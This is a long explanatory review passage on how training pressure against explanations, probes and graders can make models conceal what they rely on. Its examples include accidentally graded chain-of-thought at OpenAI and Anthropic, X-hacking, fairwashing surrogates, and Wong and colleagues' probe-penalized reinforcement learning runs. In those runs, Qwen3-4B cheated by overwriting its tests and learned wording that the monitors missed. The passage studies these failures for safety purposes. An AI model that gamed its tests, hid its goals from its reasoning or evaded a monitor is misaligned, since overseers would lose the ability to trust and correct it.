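OpenAI made a similar mistake and went further in studying it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account, which the company had shared with Redwood in draft. Language models that graded some of the training could see the trained model's reasoning. This happened in 1.5 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem when it built an automatic detector for such exposure and ran it on past training.

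OpenAI then checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the graders' scores, and found no easily measurable difference. Its test score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected. This is the closest any of these disclosures comes to a matched comparison. OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

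Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern that news of the exposure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too rare for these measurements to detect.

Two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree in 3 per cent of cases because their instructions differ slightly, so a change in 1 per cent of scores caused by seeing the reasoning would go unnoticed. Redwood describes a scenario in which the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1 per cent of the exposed episodes, and the grader lowers the reward in exactly those. The graders' average scores would hardly move. But the penalty would apply nearly every time the model mentioned the goal, so training could teach it to stop mentioning it. The general monitorability score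 might stay the same, because nothing else about the reasoning would have changed.

In this scenario, 0.1 per cent of 1.5 per cent of episodes are penalized, or 15 in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake). In a hypothetical run of 10 million episodes, the model would be penalized 150 times. Nobody has shown publicly how many such penalties it takes to suppress a rare remark, and the actual scale of OpenAI's training is a commercial secret.

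OpenAI offered evidence on this point from separate experiments, in which varying amounts of training did not change several properties of the reasoning. All but one of the experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of bad motives could change at a different rate under training. The reviewer estimated about a 3 per cent chance that the exposure had led these models to suppress misaligned goals or other worrying content.

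### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research's main objection to the Claude incidents is to how Anthropic runs its training. It argues that after finding the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its procedures so that reasoning could not be exposed to any reward again. Instead, a larger error of the same kind went unnoticed in at least three models. Redwood regards this as a warning for the development of later systems, when companies may depend heavily on safety tests and leave more of the work to AI.

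Redwood thinks that a person who inspected the exact reward input of 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. The arithmetic supports this, because if 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error.

A developer can also test for the problem automatically by editing only the reasoning in a finished episode and computing the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning affects it. This test detects pressure as well as exposure, at least for the kinds of edit the developer tries. Redwood estimates that it would have taken a few hours of work to notice the larger error and a couple of weeks to set up a fairly reliable process for preventing it.

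The post also praises Anthropic's openness and notes in the company's defence that its safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, so protecting the reasoning was not a top priority. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic concedes that errors found in training and elsewhere during Mythos Preview's development reflect a standard of rigour that would be too low for more capable models. It does not believe the errors pose significant safety risks at the model's current level of ability.

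Redwood's post praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its models' reasoning free of such pressure, but OpenAI's disclosure came later. A developer that has reported no exposure may not have looked for it, so the table's entry for Opus 4.5 is also less certain than it looks.

### Spillover from training on answers

Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes only the direct pressure. The reward for an answer still changes the probability of the reasoning that came before it, which can make the reasoning less open even when the software works as intended.

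Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut equally often whether or not its reasoning discusses the shortcut. Its answer mentions the shortcut 60 per cent of the time when the reasoning discusses it, and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. A grader that sees only the answers gives 0 to those that mention a shortcut and 1 to the rest. Reasoning that discusses the shortcut then earns 0.4 on average, and reasoning that doesn't earns 0.9. Training will therefore favour reasoning that leaves the shortcut out, even though the grader never sees the reasoning and the model still cheats as often as before.

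The other route is through the shared weights, which can carry a habit learned in answers over into the reasoning. This seems more likely if the model does not distinguish sharply between reasoning and answers, and Opus 4.6 occasionally reasons in its answers, which suggests that it does not. The grader is meant to see the answer, so it also sees any reasoning the model does there.

In an appendix to Redwood Research's post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He suspects that this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but that the accidental exposures are not the main cause. He thinks spillover from training on outputs is a more likely one. Redwood Research makes a similar point about OpenAI, where researchers have seen reinforcement learning on outputs affect the reasoning, and warns against focusing too much on accidental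 exposure. Neither post measures how much spillover contributed to any released model, so its importance relative to accidental exposure is a matter of judgement.

Models can also inherit habits from older models. Before reinforcement learning, Opus 4.6 was trained on reasoning written by earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that some models further back in this lineage had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the training examples for Mythos Preview had also passed through filters that had access to the reasoning, an exception to Anthropic's general practice. A second version of a model, trained on the same examples but without the technical error, would inherit the same habits. Comparing the two versions could therefore isolate the effect of the error, but would not show how the model would reason if no earlier model had been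 under pressure.

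## Choosing among finished models by how their explanations look

When a developer chooses among finished models by how their explanations look, the explanations affect only which model the developer uses and are not part of any loss or reward. Pruthi and colleagues chose their checkpoints in a similar way, though they had also trained with a penalty.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different things

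This kind of choice requires models that perform about equally well but have different explanations. Researchers call the set of models that perform within a small margin of the best one a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Such sets can be large. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) trained 100 decision-tree models that differed only in the random choices made during training, and all 100 performed within 2 per cent of each other. It also trained 116 graph neural networks, 32 of which came within 5 per cent of the best.

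Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP attributions of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 pairwise comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models ranked the features very differently, with a rank correlation below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, regardless of the other features' values. In a tree, the effect of work experience can depend on education, and the attributions reflect that.

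Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both classify as high-risk. One attributes 38 per cent of the decision to prior convictions, and the other attributes 42 per cent to age. Both explanations can be correct. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the data, so two models with the same score for every input would have the same attributions. The study required only that the models give the same yes-or-no answer, so they can still use the features differently. A bank that prefers tree-based models for convenience may therefore also be choosing which feature comes first in its explanations.

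### X-hacking

An analyst can exploit this variety on purpose. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result. The analyst uses automated machine learning software to try many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, then reports a model that performs at least as well as a plain baseline and has the desired explanation. Each choice behind that model would look reasonable to a reviewer.

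Sharma and colleagues used 23 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On each, they trained a standard random forest as the baseline and noted which feature had the largest average SHAP value. They then ran the search software for an hour per dataset, allowing up to 100 seconds per model. The software optimized accuracy alone, and the researchers looked at the explanations afterwards. They counted how many of the models that beat the baseline did not rank the baseline's top feature among their own top three.

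In about a third of the datasets, the search found no such model. In a similar share, the feature had dropped out of the top three in almost every model that beat the baseline. In those datasets, an honest developer who tuned for accuracy and never looked at an explanation would probably end up with the same kind of model. The search could also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. In data on heart disease, an analyst could pick a model in which height seemed to lower the risk, although other models showed the opposite or no clear trend.

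In another experiment, the search optimized for both high accuracy and a low SHAP value for a chosen feature, and used the results of earlier models to guide what it tried next. For 15 of the 23 datasets, it found a model within an hour that, as before, moved the baseline's top feature out of the top three. Fourteen of these searches took less than six minutes. The fastest took three seconds, and the slowest, on credit records, took 55 minutes.

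Sharma and colleagues also ran 12-hour searches on the top four features of every dataset, 92 features in all. For 20 of these, neither the directed search nor a random one found a model that performed well enough to defend. For most of the rest, the directed search matched the random search's lowest SHAP value about three hours sooner. For the others, the random search was ahead by about 55 minutes. The paper describes this as a threefold speed-up, but that figure seems to be the ratio of the two leads rather than a measure of how much faster the directed search was.

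Such a search is more likely to succeed when the features share more information. In simulated data with two nearly identical features, attribution could be shifted from one to the other without losing accuracy, but this became harder as the features became noisier. According to the paper, if all the features were independent, nobody could manipulate the SHAP values without changing the accuracy. The bank's data would be vulnerable because postcode carries much of the same information as race.

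These success rates do not measure how often a search finds concealed reliance on a feature. A model with a low SHAP value for height may use height less than the baseline does. Its explanation is then correct, and the analyst misleads readers only by leaving out the other models, a practice the paper calls "lying through omission". Sharma and colleagues did not test whether the selected models still responded to the feature. They also estimated SHAP values from only 100 test records, so picking the lowest of many estimates would favour models whose estimates were low partly by luck. Recalculating the chosen model's values on new records would correct for this.

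To detect X-hacking, the paper suggests that a reviewer run a similar search and plot the attributions of all the reasonable models. A reported value far from the rest would be suspicious. The check would miss cases where most of the accurate models already have the desired explanation. It would also flag an honest developer who had chosen the cleanest of many models. The paper presents no evidence that anyone has used X-hacking in practice.

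### Choosing a flattering explanation for an unfair model

Someone can also keep one model and choose among explanations of it. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short list of rules, that someone trains to imitate a complex one and then presents as its explanation. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models give the same answer. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) looked for the surrogates with the highest fidelity among those whose own unfairness stayed below a set limit.

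The study used data on income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit default, with four types of complex model and four measures of unfairness, such as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. For every combination, it found a surrogate less than half as unfair as the model it explained. The surrogates' fidelity still exceeded 92 per cent on the income data, 96 per cent on marketing, 81 per cent on reoffending and 90 per cent on credit default.

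High fidelity allows this because changing a small share of decisions can roughly halve the gap between two groups. Suppose a model approves 150 of 500 men and 65 of 500 women, a gap of 17 percentage points. A surrogate that copies every decision except that it rejects 43 of the approved men has a gap of only 8.4 points, yet it agrees with the model on 957 of the 1,000 people, or 95.7 per cent.

Testing the surrogate on new people would rarely expose it, because its fidelity and apparent unfairness stayed about the same. Updating the complex model might not expose it either. In one case, a surrogate built for a neural network matched it on 95 per cent of the income records and matched three other types of model on 93 to 95 per cent.

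Aïvodji and colleagues recommend calculating the range of unfairness among surrogates with a given fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, so fidelity was less informative about the original model's unfairness in the income data. An analyst who publishes the most sensible-looking of several faithful surrogates, with no intent to mislead, is choosing from the same range. An auditor who has the original model's predictions can avoid the problem by calculating its unfairness directly from them.

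### An honest developer with 100 models

Now suppose the bank trains 100 equally accurate models and discards every one whose attribution to race looks bad. Ten of the models do not use race, and they all look clean. The other 90 use it, but 5 per cent of them, or 4.5 on average, look clean by chance. If the bank picks one of the 14.5 clean-looking models at random, the chance that it does not use race is 10 in 14.5, or 69 per cent. If 99 of the 100 models use race, about five of them look clean by chance, and the chance of picking the one that does not use race is 17 per cent.

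In general, if h is the share of honest models and c is the share of the others that look clean, the chance that a clean-looking model is honest is:

h / (h + (1 − h) · c)

| Honest models among 100 | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10 | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% | 5% |

As in the earlier example of 100 loan models, selection raises the chance of deploying both honest and concealing models. If ten of the 100 are honest and c is 5 per cent, the chance rises from 10 to 69 per cent for an honest model and from 4.5 to 31 per cent for one that conceals its use of race.

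The 5 per cent figure is invented, and none of these studies measured the real share. A model could look clean by chance because its response is flat at the recorded values or the estimate is noisy. The share probably varies a lot between datasets, as the success of X-hacking did.

The bank might instead pick the model with the lowest attribution. This is safe if some candidates ignore race entirely and the measurement is exact, since no attribution can be lower than zero. If every candidate uses race at least slightly, the bank can end up choosing a model whose heavy use of race is hidden over one whose slight use is visible.

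A second check helps if it wrongly passes different models from the first. Suppose one model in 100 is honest, and the second check, like the first, passes 5 per cent of the others, independently of the first. On average, about 0.25 of the 99 others would pass both, so a model that passed both would be honest in 80 per cent of cases, up from 17 per cent with the first check alone. If the second check made the same mistakes as the first, the figure would stay at 17 per cent.

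*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check called AXE for this kind of choice. AXE takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and tries to predict the model's output from those features alone, using the most similar real records. If the prediction is poor, the explanation has probably missed something important. Because AXE uses only real records, a model cannot defeat it by behaving differently on artificial inputs. Rawal and colleagues report that it caught every attack of that type in their tests. It would probably be less useful when features are redundant. If postcode predicts the model's decisions as well as race does, an explanation that lists only postcode would score well even if the model uses race.

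### One choice and many rounds

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing one of 100 models therefore supplies at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, however carefully the bank compares them. Suppose an elaborate way of hiding the use of race arises by chance in one trained model in a million. Selecting such a model would take about 20 bits, and a set of 100 models has about a 0.01 per cent chance of containing at least one.

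Selection can pick out concealment only if the candidates already differ in how much they conceal. If all 90 models that use race show it plainly, only honest models look clean, and the bank's choice is safe. If all 90 hide it, the bank cannot use the attribution to tell the models apart, so it gets an honest one 10 per cent of the time, as it would by picking at random. The choice itself does not make concealment more likely in either case.

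This limit no longer applies if the bank keeps retraining from the model it chose. Suppose it makes 100 slightly different copies of that model, picks the one with the lowest attribution to race, and repeats the process from there. Each round can add 6.6 bits, so ten rounds can add 66.

Suppose the copies are equally accurate and their attributions are normally distributed around the parent's, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the parent's value. The lowest of 100 will then be about 25 per cent below the parent's on average. After ten rounds, the attribution will have fallen to about 6 per cent of its original value, because each round's reduction builds on the last. If the bank had instead made the same total of 1,000 copies directly from the original and chosen once, the attribution would have fallen only to about 68 per cent.

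With repeated retraining, the bank will gradually reduce the model's use of race if the copies differ mainly in how much they use it, but will gradually hide that use if they differ mainly in how flat their response is at the recorded values. Reinforcement learning with a probe's score as the reward accumulates changes in a similar way. The directed search for X-hacking lies between a single choice and repeated retraining because it used earlier results to choose which settings to try, but trained each model without adjusting its weights to the explanation.

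### Validating and training against the same test

Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that selecting models with a test is different in kind from training against the test, and safer. In his example, developers have a list of training ideas, 10 per cent of which produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. They also have a test that 90 per cent of aligned models pass and 90 per cent of misaligned ones fail. But a small change to the weights would let any failing model pass.

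If the developers add a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the misaligned models to make that small change and pass. A passing model would then be aligned only about 10 per cent of the time, the same as with no test. If the developers instead save the test for the end, discard any model that fails, and try another idea from the list, a passing model is aligned 50 per cent of the time, because nine aligned and nine misaligned models pass out of every 100 tested.

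He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but if a poster announces the test in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

The 50 per cent figure follows from his assumptions, but he presents the 10 per cent figure as an intuition about what training would do. His conclusion that training against a detector is "doomed" seems too strong, because some penalties did change behaviour, such as the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST.

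MacDermott also acknowledges limits on the case for validation. Developers usually search more cleverly than at random, and they often look for the best score instead of a passing one, so they can still overfit to the test, though he notes that in practice this is much less of a problem than in training. A weak test also helps little when alignment is rare. If 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a passing model is aligned about 2 per cent of the time.

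A reply to his post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that either approach can be better. It writes the odds that a passing model is aligned as a product:

odds after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes the test is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or a 50 per cent chance. Training on the test may lower the first factor, which measures how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models, but raise the second, the odds that a model is aligned before it is tested. If every model passed after such training, the test would be useless, but if 60 per cent of the models were now aligned, the developers would still do better than with the untouched test. According to the reply, this is more plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake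 the test and its values are still forming.

The reply also questions how much can be inferred from the similar weights of failing and passing models. If the original loss is ten units lower for the failing model, a one-unit penalty may change very little. If the original loss is nearly the same for both, the same penalty could push training towards the model that passes without being aligned.

Its objection about independence affects validation more directly. MacDermott treats each training idea as an independent draw with a 10 per cent chance of success, but the ideas come from the same community and may share mistakes. Suppose it is equally likely that 20 per cent of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10 per cent, but developers who keep trying until a model passes will eventually get one in either case, and overall it will be aligned only 35 per cent of the time. If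 the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that it is aligned is only 19 per cent, because ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work.

In MacDermott's example, 18 per cent of models pass, so developers would need between five and six training runs on average to get one that passes. In the reply's hypothetical case, each run costs $10 billion. A company that could afford only three runs would have a 45 per cent chance of getting a passing model, and might be tempted to deploy one that failed.

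The reply recommends using failed runs to learn which training ideas are bad, rather than simply drawing again from the same list. That would probably raise the share of aligned models. But the test results would then guide what the developers try next, so the developers could gradually learn to produce models that pass without being aligned.

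## How gradient access, differentiability and training time change the pressure

The seven cases differ in several respects at once. The table lists them roughly from full gradient access to none. Probe rewards have two rows because those two experiments ended so differently.

| Case | Purpose | Signal | Gradient access | Length of training | Check for concealed reliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
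| Heo and colleagues | mislead | saliency map | full | short further training | pixel removal, on one network | misleading maps, reliance probably unchanged |
| Ross and colleagues | remove a shortcut | input gradient | full | whole training run | accuracy with the shortcut broken | shortcut mostly removed, less success on harder data |
| Dimanov and colleagues | mislead | gradient of the loss | full | 100 steps on a trained network | comparison with networks denied the feature | low attributions, remaining use unclear |
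| Pruthi and colleagues | mislead | attention weights | full | ten passes through the data | accuracy without the forbidden words | reliance concealed in most tasks |
| Prasad and colleagues | reduce false statements | probe score | none | 360 steps | web search by another model | fewer false statements |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | reward correct answers | probe score | none | 100 steps | exact checker | near-perfect scores for wrong answers |
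| Claude's exposed reasoning | mostly none (errors) | reasoning text | none through the grader | under 0.01 to about 8 per cent of episodes | none that isolates the exposure | unknown |
| Choice among finished models | either | SHAP values | none | none on the signal | none | clean-looking models often easy to find |

Gradient access alone does not predict the outcome. Ross and colleagues differentiated through their explanation and mostly removed the shortcut, while Yeung and Ramaswamy never differentiated through their probe and still got a model that fooled it. Gradient access and intent to mislead also tend to occur together in these cases. In three of the four with full access, someone wanted a misleading explanation, so a simple comparison could mistake an effect of intent for an effect of gradient access.

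### What an attacker adds to the same loss

An attacker who uses the same loss as an honest developer can still choose the target, the coefficient, the stopping point and the checkpoint. The target probably matters most, because a model that needs the penalized information can hardly stay accurate without hiding that it uses it. Heo and colleagues tuned λ and the learning rate for each attack, and Pruthi and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the least attention on the penalized tokens.

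Choosing among training runs can turn a rare accident into a reliable result. Suppose a penalty leads to concealment in one run out of ten. A developer who trains once has a 10 per cent chance of producing a model that conceals. An attacker who tries 24 settings and keeps any run that conceals has a 92 per cent chance of getting one, if the runs are independent.

An honest developer who tries 24 settings and keeps the most accurate model with a clean explanation may not be much safer. Like the checkpoint rule of Pruthi and colleagues, this choice favours models that conceal their use of an unwanted feature whenever that feature helps with the task.

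The developer can avoid this by adding tests and data that would ruin an attack. A test that does not rely on the penalized explanation, such as changing the race entry, would expose the training runs that produced concealment. Better data can also make the unwanted behaviour less rewarding during training.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give an example of the effect of data in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the tests that determined its reward, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. With no monitor, and therefore no penalty, all the runs on hard problems ended in cheating. When they mixed in easier problems, which raised the share the model could solve at the start from 20 to 49 per cent, only 60 per cent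 of the runs ended in cheating.

### A gradient that exists and a gradient that training uses

A differentiable signal and gradient access are easy to confuse because the early cases had both. Wong and colleagues had only the differentiable signal. They ran a probe on the activations of the model they were training, but their algorithm used only the value of the probe's score, not its gradient. The frozen copy at Goodfire removed even that unused gradient.

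Rounding can remove a gradient too. Suppose a probe's score is 0.62, and the developer turns every score above 0.5 into a penalty of 1. A slight change in the weights might lower the score to 0.61, but the penalty would still be 1. The penalty's slope is zero almost everywhere, so differentiating through it gives no useful direction for changing the weights. A policy gradient can still use the rounded penalty, because it compares answers on different sides of the threshold.

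A gradient that isn't used in training cannot affect the update. Differentiability matters because it lets a developer use the gradient later, perhaps for efficiency. However, developers may find it more convenient to use a probe only for rewards. In the discussion of *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one participant points out that such a probe is easier to add to existing training software because it can run separately from the code that computes gradients. The participant considers this use less worrying but thinks it could still break the probe.

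A person's verdict has no gradient. But people cannot judge every output in a long training run, so developers train a reward model to predict human verdicts. This model is a neural network whose prediction changes smoothly with its input.

Whether the gradient can reach the weights of the model being trained depends on the reward model's input. If the input is text, the gradient stops at the words, because the model being trained chose each word from a fixed list. Developers therefore normally use the reward model's prediction as a reward. If the input is a saliency map or a set of activations, the gradient can pass through the reward model and its input into the weights, because the input consists of continuous numbers.

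A developer might ask experts to approve or reject saliency maps, train a reward model on their answers, and add its prediction to the loss. Although the experts give only yes-or-no verdicts, the developer then has full gradient access to the penalty. The human feedback on decision processes that Olah and colleagues hoped for in 2018 could easily take this form. An expert can decline to judge a strange map, but the reward model scores every map, including those unlike any in its training data. Training the main model against this penalty may produce many such maps.

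### What each update conveys

| Use of the signal | What the signal adds to an update |
|---|---|
| Penalty differentiated through the explanation | a slope for every weight |
| Graded reward or penalty | a number for every sampled output |
| Thresholded penalty | a yes or no for every sampled output |
| Screening | a list of outputs to leave out |
| Choice among finished models | one choice, after training |

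Wong and colleagues used 256 answers per step, so a yes-or-no penalty supplied at most 256 bits per step, or about 102,000 bits over 400 steps. Differentiating through the probe could have supplied a slope for each of roughly 4 billion weights at every step. The difference in usable information is smaller than it appears from these numbers, because all the slopes come from the same probe. The more important difference is that only the gradient through the probe shows how to lower an answer's score without changing the answer.

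Training on a reward can change how a model represents its answers. Wong and colleagues measured this by applying the probe to the same text with the trained model's activations and with the original model's. In every run that penalized the probe's score, the model first learned wording that the probe misjudged, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. With a probe trained on other kinds of data, the shift lowered the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

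The rotation argument neither predicts nor rules out this shift, because it applies only to changes that leave every output as likely as before, and here the outputs changed a great deal. Training that favours innocent-looking answers may also strengthen the activations that accompany them, as lowering both weights did in the two-weight example, but Wong and colleagues did not establish the mechanism.

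The most informative comparison varied how a monitor's verdict entered training: as a penalty proportional to the score, as an all-or-nothing penalty, or through screening, which dropped flagged answers from the update. The experiments also varied the size of the penalty and the threshold for applying it. Stronger signals suppressed cheating more but also shifted the activations more, though the relationship with activations was much weaker. With the proportional penalty at double weight, 40 per cent of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers that the probe rated as harmless.

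Screening completely prevented the shift in activations, but models still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed. This makes sense because a dropped answer gets neither a reward nor a penalty. A cheating answer that the probe misses keeps its full reward, so training still makes it more common.

A probe can also lose accuracy in runs that look successful. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs, then used it as a penalty in runs with seven new seeds. The penalty suppressed cheating well, but the shift in activations averaged 0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe. A developer who looked only at behaviour might have kept trusting a probe that had lost accuracy.

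Yeung and Ramaswamy propose a way to use a probe in training without creating any pressure to score well on it. The exact checker still supplies the reward for each answer, but the algorithm subtracts from that reward the average probe score of the other answers to the same prompt. Because this average does not depend on the answer in question, subtracting it can make the updates less noisy without changing which answers they make more likely on average. The students wrote the code but did not run the comparison.

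### How a penalty can help first and harm later

Bad outputs that the monitor catches have little effect on the updates once a penalty has made them rare. The outcome then depends on how the reward for honest outputs compares with the reward for bad outputs that the monitor misses, as in the earlier example of falsehoods that a probe misses. How much of this a developer sees depends on how long training runs.

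Suppose a concealing output has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and each update raises its log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in its favour, by 0.05. The log-odds start at −9.21 and reach zero, or even odds, after about 184 updates. After 100 updates, the probability is still only 1.5 per cent, so an experiment that ended there would find almost no concealment. The probability then rises from 5 to 95 per cent between updates 125 and 243.

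Policy-gradient training also has to sample such an output before rewarding it. At 64 samples per update, the first example takes about 156 updates on average to appear. The chance of its appearing is 47 per cent by update 100 and 90 per cent by update 360. If the log-odds started to rise only after the first example, reaching even odds would take about 340 updates on average.

Real training is less regular than this. Rewarding similar outputs can make a concealing output more likely before it first appears, and a single example may have too little effect to start a steady rise. A gradient through the explanation can change the activations directly, without waiting for an example. But the slower method isn't necessarily safer, because it also takes longer to remove the bad outputs that the monitor catches, and the model samples more alternatives in the meantime.

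Suppose 20 per cent of outputs are honest, 0.01 per cent are concealed bad outputs, and the rest are bad outputs that the monitor catches. Each update raises the log-odds of honest outputs relative to caught ones by 0.05. Concealed outputs receive slightly more reward than honest ones, so each update raises their log-odds relative to honest outputs by 0.02.

| Update | Honest | Bad and caught | Bad and concealed |
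|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 80.0% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 97.0% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 140 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 83.2% | <0.01% | 16.8% |
| 380 | 50.0% | <0.01% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 8.3% | <0.01% | 91.7% |

Bad outputs fall from 80 per cent to about 1.2 per cent at update 140, then rise to 92 per cent by update 500. The monitor catches steadily fewer bad outputs throughout, so a developer who relied on it would see only improvement. If honest outputs received more reward than concealed ones, concealed outputs would never come to dominate, and longer training would make the model better.

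Experiments fit both possibilities. In the students' first run, the probe's score and the true score diverged after about 30 steps. Wong and colleagues extended their runs on easier problems from 400 to 800 steps and found only minor differences in cheating and performance.

### Over-optimized stand-ins

The best measurements of such a rise and fall come from research on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models. Because the large model defined the true score, they could see when the true score stopped rising with the smaller models' scores.

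They measured how far a model had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of its outputs with those of the original model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score followed these curves:

best of n answers: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from choosing the best of n answers peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. In reinforcement learning without a divergence penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to training time.

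Choosing the best of n answers uses no gradient, but it also led to over-optimization. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence to reach the same degree of over-optimization, but when the two methods scored equally on the stand-in, their true scores were fairly similar. Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing divergence had about the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The experiments used GPT-3 models and scores for text, so the constants can't be applied to probes or saliency maps.

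*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. These methods still overoptimize because the preference data are an imperfect record of what people want.

How far a developer can safely optimize depends on the amount of such data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average gain cannot exceed:

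σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the chance that a given answer is a candidate for a given prompt. The data can cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for any one prompt. The best of N normally distributed values is only about σ · √(2 · log N) above the average, which is why the limit grows so slowly.

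If p is 0.01, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.3σ and a million allow at most 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by just over a third. Beyond that limit, allowing more divergence cannot bring further gains and risks over-optimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a reward model with 70 billion weights, and reported a close fit.

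If the same law held for probes, which nobody has shown, the number of labels would matter little. Prasad and colleagues trained their correction probe on 489,260 labelled examples, and with a hundred times fewer, the limit would be only about a fifth lower. The shortage of data therefore seems less likely to have caused the students' failure than the mixture of style and correctness in their data.

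Wong and colleagues give stronger evidence that the pattern of errors matters. They built artificial monitors that took the correct label for whether an answer cheated and reversed it at random in 10 or 30 per cent of cases, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. These monitors did at least as well as probes and language-model judges of the same or higher accuracy.

A pattern in the monitor's errors is so valuable because of how the rewards were set. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. With a monitor that was 90 per cent accurate and made random errors, a cheating answer earned 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned more, about 1.25, given a 35 per cent chance of solving the problem and a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. But if a monitor with the same overall accuracy always misses one style of cheating,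 an answer in that style earns 3.5 every time.

The same arithmetic may partly explain why easier problems helped. If the model solves a share s of the problems honestly, honesty earns more reward than dishonesty once a random monitor's accuracy exceeds 1 − s/2. That threshold is 82.5 per cent when s is 35 per cent and 75 per cent when s is 50 per cent.

### The missing experiment

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* comes close to testing gradient access directly. The researchers trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, with toxicity probes in two ways. In one, they trained it on toxic comments, included a probe's score in the loss, and differentiated through that score. In the other, the original model generated five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the probe's scores to pick the least toxic as the preferred example and the most toxic as the rejected one.

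With the penalty, 35 per cent of the model's answers were toxic, compared with 38 per cent after the same training without it. The probes used in training had an AUC between 0.94 and 0.96 with the penalty and 0.97 without it. With the chosen pairs, toxic answers fell from 23 per cent to 14 or 15 per cent, and the AUC was about 0.98.

The apparent advantage of leaving out the gradient may have another cause, because the methods also differed in other ways. One model learned to imitate toxic comments, while the other learned from its own answers. The probe also scored the pairs before training began, so it never rewarded anything new that the model learned to write. Each result comes from one random seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts.

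In a third condition, an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs, and a freshly trained probe then reached an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.93 when a single probe had chosen them. The classifier did not use the activations, so in this run pressure on the text alone was followed by worse detection than selection by a probe.

Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and often changed one factor at a time, but they never differentiated through the probe. A decisive experiment would add that to their design and use the same model, data and probe throughout.

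| Factor | Runs to compare |
|---|---|
| Gradient access | a live probe's score in the loss, and the same score as a reward |
| Detail of the signal | the full score as a reward, and the score rounded to yes or no |
| Effect of activations on the score | a live probe, and the same probe on a frozen copy |
| Training time | checkpoints from each run, continued well past its best result |
| Starting point | a new model, and one that already relies on the unwanted feature |
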